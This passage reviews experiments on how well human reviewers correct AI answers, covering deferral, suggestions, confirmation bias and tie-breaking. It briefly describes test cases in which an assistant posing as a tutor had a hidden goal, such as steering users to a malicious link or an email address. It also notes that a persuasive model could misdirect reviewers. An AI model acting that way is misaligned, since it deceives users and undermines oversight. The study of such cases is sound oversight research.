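In *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025), deferring a few questions to a human seems to greatly reduce errors for some models. The test used 500 of the hardest problems from MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics problems. Reasoning models tend to write more before answering when they are likely to be wrong, so the system deferred the questions on which the model had written the most. For Qwen3 235B, deferring 7.5% of the questions cut the error rate from 2.8% to 0.5%. For DeepSeek R1, deferring up to 20% cut it from 5.8% to 3%. The method brought no improvement for OpenAI's o3.

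No human took part. Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert answers every question instantly and perfectly, and they calculate the error rate only on the questions the model kept. Their result is therefore about selective prediction. It shows that reasoning length is a good sign of which Qwen3 answers are likely to be wrong, but not that a person would have got those questions right.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a human reviewer would have to be. Qwen3 got about 14 of the 500 questions wrong. The system deferred about 38, and the model got about 2 of the rest wrong, so about 12 of the deferred answers were wrong and 26 were right. A reviewer would have to get more than about two thirds of the deferred questions right to improve on the model. The overall error rate would fall to about 1.2% if the reviewer got 90% of them right, but rise to about 3.5%,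 worse than not deferring, if the reviewer got only 60% right.

If people and models find the same questions hard, a reviewer will be less accurate on the deferred questions than on questions in general. Zellinger and Thomson call this problem "accuracy drag". In Mozannar and Sontag's photograph experiment, the simulated reviewer was right 95.2% of the time overall, but only about 93% of the time on the images that the system deferred (calculated from their results).

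They advise choosing reviewers by their performance on the questions the model finds hard. They speculate that excellent mathematicians may do worse than the model on routine problems, which bore them, and better on problems that need imagination. If so, a test that included routine problems could reject the best reviewers. By the same reasoning, someone hiring reviewers for constraint violations should test them on violations, including some in which the constraint is known to be wrong.

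## Can human reviewers judge the cases sent to them?

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how often people can correct a model and whether a system can predict when they will. Between November 2025 and February 2026, they gave the same 1,886 questions to more than 420 paid online workers and to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

### How often people correct the model

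The questions came from nine existing tests. Some required specialist knowledge, reasoning or a web search, and others were about a long story. In three of the tests, the workers read a record of what an AI assistant had done and judged whether it was behaving suspiciously. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

Xu and colleagues dropped one test because the model got 98% of it right, and used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their rules for choosing between the model's answer and the workers'. On the other 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and individual workers 43.5%. When three workers voted, the majority was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules took the workers' answer when the model was unsure and the workers were more confident, and were right 69.3% of the time. That is about four more questions than the model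 got right alone, and the experiment was far too small to show whether such a gain is real.

The workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A rule that found all of these would have reached about 78% accuracy, so the actual rules achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain. They relied on the model's confidence, which was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the questions about suspicious behaviour, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

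Sorting cases by the kind of threat might work better than sorting them by confidence. In one test, an assistant that posed as a tutor had a hidden goal. The cases that only the workers caught involved manipulation, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while those that only the model caught involved technical threats, such as links disguised as educational resources. This pattern comes from a small number of cases, and Xu and colleagues did not test sorting by kind of threat.

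An earlier study of fact-checking had more encouraging results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that people were right 80.6% of the time, a model 87.7%, and the two combined 89.3%, according to figures given by Xu and colleagues. Jain also directed the newer study. People were only 7 points behind the model in the earlier study, compared with 19 in the newer one, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

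The newer result may understate how well experts would do, because the workers had no special training and many of the questions were at graduate level. Reviewers may also help less with models stronger than GPT-5-mini, which is small. A stronger model would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct, and those would probably be harder to spot.

### Showing reviewers the model's answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to help the workers. For the 191 questions on which the model was least confident, they showed a new group the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions they kept for testing, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. When the workers voted, accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

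| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Workers shown two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Workers given parts of the question | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

About two thirds of the gain came from questions the model had already answered correctly. That part of the gain is of little use to a designer, because the system could have reported the model's answer without human review.

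When the model's own answer was wrong, the workers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because one of the two suggestions was sometimes correct. When they rejected the suggestion, they were right 29% of the time.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people rely on the model too much, but the evidence is only suggestive. On the model's mistakes, workers who saw suggestions did no worse than workers who saw none. Judging by the published margins of error, the difference between a 17-point gain and a 5-point gain could also be due to chance.

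The workers also rejected correct suggestions. On 20 of the 191 questions, one of the two suggestions was right but the majority chose something else. In two of the tests, the right answer was often the second suggestion, so they may have settled on the first and paid less attention to the other.

Xu and colleagues think the effect of a suggestion depends largely on how easy it is to check. A suggestion about a long story gives the reader something specific to look for, which takes less effort than rereading everything. On tedious problems, such as a long chain of nested true-or-false conditions, checking the suggestion takes as much work as solving the problem. People then seem to use the suggestion as a shortcut, including some who would have reached the right answer alone.

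### Dividing the question into parts

A third group worked on questions that the model had divided into about nine parts on average. The model answered every part on which it was at least 80% confident, the workers answered the rest, and the model combined the results. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 26.3%.

The method helped with questions made up of several separate web searches, where the workers' majority answer went from 45% right to 55%. On questions about long stories, the majority went from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model answered nearly all the parts of those questions itself and also scored 62.5% alone. On graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Each figure is rough because it is based on 12 to 20 questions.

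The method got all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour wrong. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening topics such as weeds and cats. None was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so no worker's answer could have exposed it.

The same thing could easily happen with a broken constraint. If a model splits the pillow clip into smaller questions, a reviewer might have to confirm the height in each frame and the time between frames. The reviewer could answer every question correctly without anyone asking whether the pillow was in free fall.

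### Researching an answer after seeing it

The workers who answered without help spent about three minutes on each question, so a more careful reviewer might do better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave reviewers much more time and money, hiring 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks at $17.50 a question. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, evidence law, surgery, or translation into Lojban, an invented language.

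For each question, the participants went through these steps:

1. They read the question and gave a probability for each answer.
2. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
3. They gave new probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

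Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, and those without the list were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by copying its answers.

Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than just after reading it. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A participant who confirms one minor claim in a long explanation may come to trust the conclusion as well.

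Another explanation is that the research misled people. When GPT-4 gets a question wrong, most accessible web pages may also support the wrong answer, and they could mislead someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who researched the same questions with and without seeing GPT-4's answer.

Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the questions without any AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Their standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answers. The lowest score among the ten was 50%, and two people scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to settle much, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But this is what we would expect if seeing the model's answer pulls reviewers'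 accuracy towards the model's, which helps weak reviewers and holds back strong ones.

Recchia and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves, and in the second they added a $15 payment for every correct answer. Participants still became more confident in wrong answers after doing research.

In the first wave, people who received the list of research questions did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%), and the second wave showed no significant difference. The list may have failed because it was not very good. Experts judged only about 40% of its questions likely to help a non-expert.

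In a preliminary experiment, 192 online workers each discussed four such questions with GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right on exactly three of the four. The workers were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. After the conversation, they correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. The published averages imply that they also wrongly answered about 100 questions that it had got right, so their final answers were less accurate overall than its direct answers.

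In 40 of the 72 successes, people drew out contradictions or combined what they learned from different lines of questioning. In another 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. Contradictions are useful evidence when a model is confused, but would be less so when it is wrong but consistent.

Before the conversation, half of the workers read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both answers. They did better than the other workers when GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong, and no worse when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing a reviewer the best case for each side therefore looks promising. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, cautions that its results apply to simple methods like these and are little evidence about more elaborate ones, such as a debate over several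 rounds.

### When people know something the model does not

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Some participants credited techniques such as cross-examining the model.

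Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests that people used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. The longer conversations may simply reflect harder questions, so the figures don't show that cross-examination does harm. But they aren't evidence that it produced the gain on the factual questions.

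If Recchia and colleagues are right, the gain came from facts the people knew and the model lacked, and it should shrink as models learn more. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. People and an AI system together usually did worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate than the people, but did better than either alone when the people were more accurate.

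The same may apply when an answer breaks a constraint. A technician who has seen the shelf can correct a tracker, even one that measures heights far better than they do. A physicist who has seen only the clip the tracker used has less to add.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

If seeing the model's answer spoils a reviewer's judgment, the obvious remedy is to ask for the judgment first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining human and model judgments on questions with two possible answers. In the usual arrangement, the model gives advice and a person makes the final decision. In the paper's alternative, a person and the model answer independently. The system accepts their answer if they agree, and otherwise a second person, who also judges without the model's help, breaks the tie.

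The study used ten existing datasets, with about 42,000 judgments by 1,229 people, rather than a new trial. It calculated what would have happened if one person's unaided answer had settled disagreements between another person and the model. The tasks included spotting skin cancer, fake videos and false headlines. Tie-breaking was more accurate than advice from the model in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Real tie-breakers might judge differently because they would know the case was disputed.

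The advantage comes from how people respond to disagreement. When the model's answer contradicted a person's own judgment, the person switched to it only 34% of the time if it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Tie-breakers agreed with the model in 71% of the disputes where it was right, and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. They were worse at catching its mistakes, but more accurate overall because the model was right in most disputes.

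Doing better than advised people is a fairly low standard, though, because always accepting the model's answer would also do better. The person and the model disagreed in about 34 of every hundred cases, and the model was right in about 21 of those. At the average rates that Berger and colleagues report, advised people would settle about 18 of the 34 correctly, and tie-breakers about 21. Tie-breaking only matched the model alone on these averages, though it did better in some datasets and worse in others.

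When the model is strong, tie-breaking lowers accuracy unless the people are also very accurate. Two people can overrule the model only if both disagree with it. Suppose each person is right with probability p and the model with probability a, and their errors are independent. Overruling the model corrects a mistake with probability p²(1 − a) and replaces a right answer with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)²a. Overruling therefore helps on balance only if the square of a person's odds of being right is larger than the model's odds. If the model is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so each person needs odds of 3 to 1, which means being right 75% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, each person needs to be right about 91% of the time.

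Expertise reduces the benefit of independent judgment but does not remove it. Dermatologists in these datasets who saw an explanation of the model's answer did no better than those who saw the answer alone, and tie-breaking was 3 points more accurate than either. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, tie-breaking was more accurate than advice by 8 points for the least accurate third of people and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third.

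The weakest results came from fake hotel reviews, which people could tell from real ones only 51% of the time. When people saw the model's answer with an explanation or its accuracy rate, they sometimes did better than tie-breaking. The model was right 87% of the time on this task, and a tie-breaker who guesses rejects half of the model's correct answers in disputes.

These results are compatible with those of Recchia and colleagues, whose participants mostly deferred to the model. The people in their preliminary experiment were right only 55% of the time beforehand, so most had no real opinion of their own. Many of the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets did have an opinion, and they usually kept it. Asking reviewers to judge first therefore protects their judgment, but it may also make them reluctant to change it when the model is right. Tie-breaking avoids this problem because the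 first reviewer is never asked to reconsider.

### Reviewing a violation

Reviewers often have an opinion about an answer that breaks a constraint before they examine it, because they already know the constraint and believe it. They may also know that the model is better than they are. They will tend to reject the answer if they trust the constraint and accept it if they trust the model, and they can do either without looking closely at the case.

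None of these experiments was designed to show people a correct answer that broke a rule they believed. The closest measurement is that people adopted correct advice that contradicted their own judgment 34% of the time. Those judgments were often quick impressions of a photograph or a headline. A physicist's belief in a textbook result is probably stronger, so the rate could be even lower. But a law, unlike a first impression, usually comes with conditions that the physicist can check.

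In the earlier comparison of two models, the weak model was right in 5 of its 105 violations and the strong one in 9 of its 11. The table shows the share of these violations in which a reviewer would correctly judge whether the model was right, if the rates from Berger and colleagues applied.

| How the reviewer decides | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 5% | 82% |
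| Rejects every answer | 95% | 18% |
| Like people who receive advice | 78% | 42% |
| Like tie-breakers | 48% | 67% |

With the strong model, reviewers who behaved like people receiving advice would reject about six of its nine correct answers. Reviewers who acted as tie-breakers would do better, but not as well as someone who accepted everything. With the weak model, both kinds of reviewer would do worse than someone who rejected every violation without reading it.

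Reviewers like these are useful only when the answers that break the constraint are a fairly even mix of right and wrong. At the advised people's rates, review is more accurate than both accepting all these answers and rejecting them all only if between 37% and 55% of them are right. At the tie-breakers' rates, the range is 43% to 62%. Outside these ranges, a designer who knew roughly how often the constraint was at fault would make fewer errors by always accepting or always rejecting.

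A reviewer could build up an excellent record by rejecting every violation from the weak model. If the designer then replaced the weak model with the strong one, the same habit would usually be wrong, and the reviewer would have no reason to notice. For answers that break the constraint, the designer therefore needs to know both the share of correct ones each reviewer accepts and the share of wrong ones they reject.

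### Asking the reviewer an easier question

In most of these experiments, people had to answer the same question as the model. But someone reviewing a violation can often answer a narrower question. For the pillow, the designer could ask "Is anything holding it up?" instead of "Is 1.16 metres correct?" Anyone can answer the first question by watching the clip, without estimating a height or knowing any physics.

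Suppose reviewers answer this question correctly 90% of the time, whether or not there is a shelf, and the tracker's answer is right exactly when there is one. Reviewing then beats both fixed policies whenever the tracker is right in 10% to 90% of its violations. This range is much wider than before because the question changed, even though reviewers are no better at measuring heights.

The reviewer can also answer without seeing the model's output, which makes them less likely to defer to it. But Recchia and colleagues warn that people who can guess what a model claimed may be biased even if they never see the claim. A reviewer who receives only violations knows that the tracker reported something other than free fall. Mixing in ordinary clips would make this less obvious. It takes more of the reviewer's time, but reviewers should be checking a sample of them anyway.

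Asking a reviewer whether the law applies helps only if somebody knows the law's conditions. For the gluon amplitudes, the useful question would have been whether the standard argument that they are zero involves dividing by zero for the momenta in question. Many physicists could answer that, including many who could not have derived the new formula. But the physicists who presumed that the amplitudes were zero had overlooked this condition, so they would not have listed it as something to check.

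The model could propose the condition, for example by reporting that the pillow seems to be resting on something. The reviewer then has one specific claim to check, which is the kind of help that worked best in the reading questions. But a persuasive model could draw the reviewer's attention to a condition that doesn't matter. GPT-4's research lists are a reason for caution about letting a model choose what to check, although GPT-4 is old and newer models may choose better. Showing the reviewer the best case for the law as well would be sensible, since arguments for both sides seemed to help when GPT-3.5 was wrong.

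If software has checked a formal proof of the answer, the reviewer only has to judge the proof's assumptions and whether the formal statement means what people intended. For the amplitudes, a physicist would have to read the definitions and the restriction to certain aligned momenta, which is much less work than checking the whole derivation.

Checking an answer without a formal proof is not always easier than solving the problem. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues (2025), who found that language models often fail to show that a subtly wrong program is wrong, even when they can solve the same problem themselves. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty finding the flaw in a long argument.

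The designer can also ask the reviewer which new measurement would settle the matter. The reviewer can answer by finding a case where the law and the model predict different results, without deciding which is right. One more frame of video, taken a tenth of a second later, should show the pillow at about 0.44 metres if it is falling and still at 1.16 metres if it is on a shelf. A reviewer can easily see a difference of 72 centimetres, even if they already have a strong opinion about which answer is right.

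Choosing a measurement takes some skill, because a poorly chosen one may be consistent with both answers. Another reading from the same frame would show the pillow at 1.16 metres again even if the camera or the tracking software was at fault. A ruler on the wall or a second camera would be a better test. Sometimes no measurement is available. The disputed gluon amplitudes, for example, do not occur in ordinary collisions, so a reviewer could only check the mathematics.
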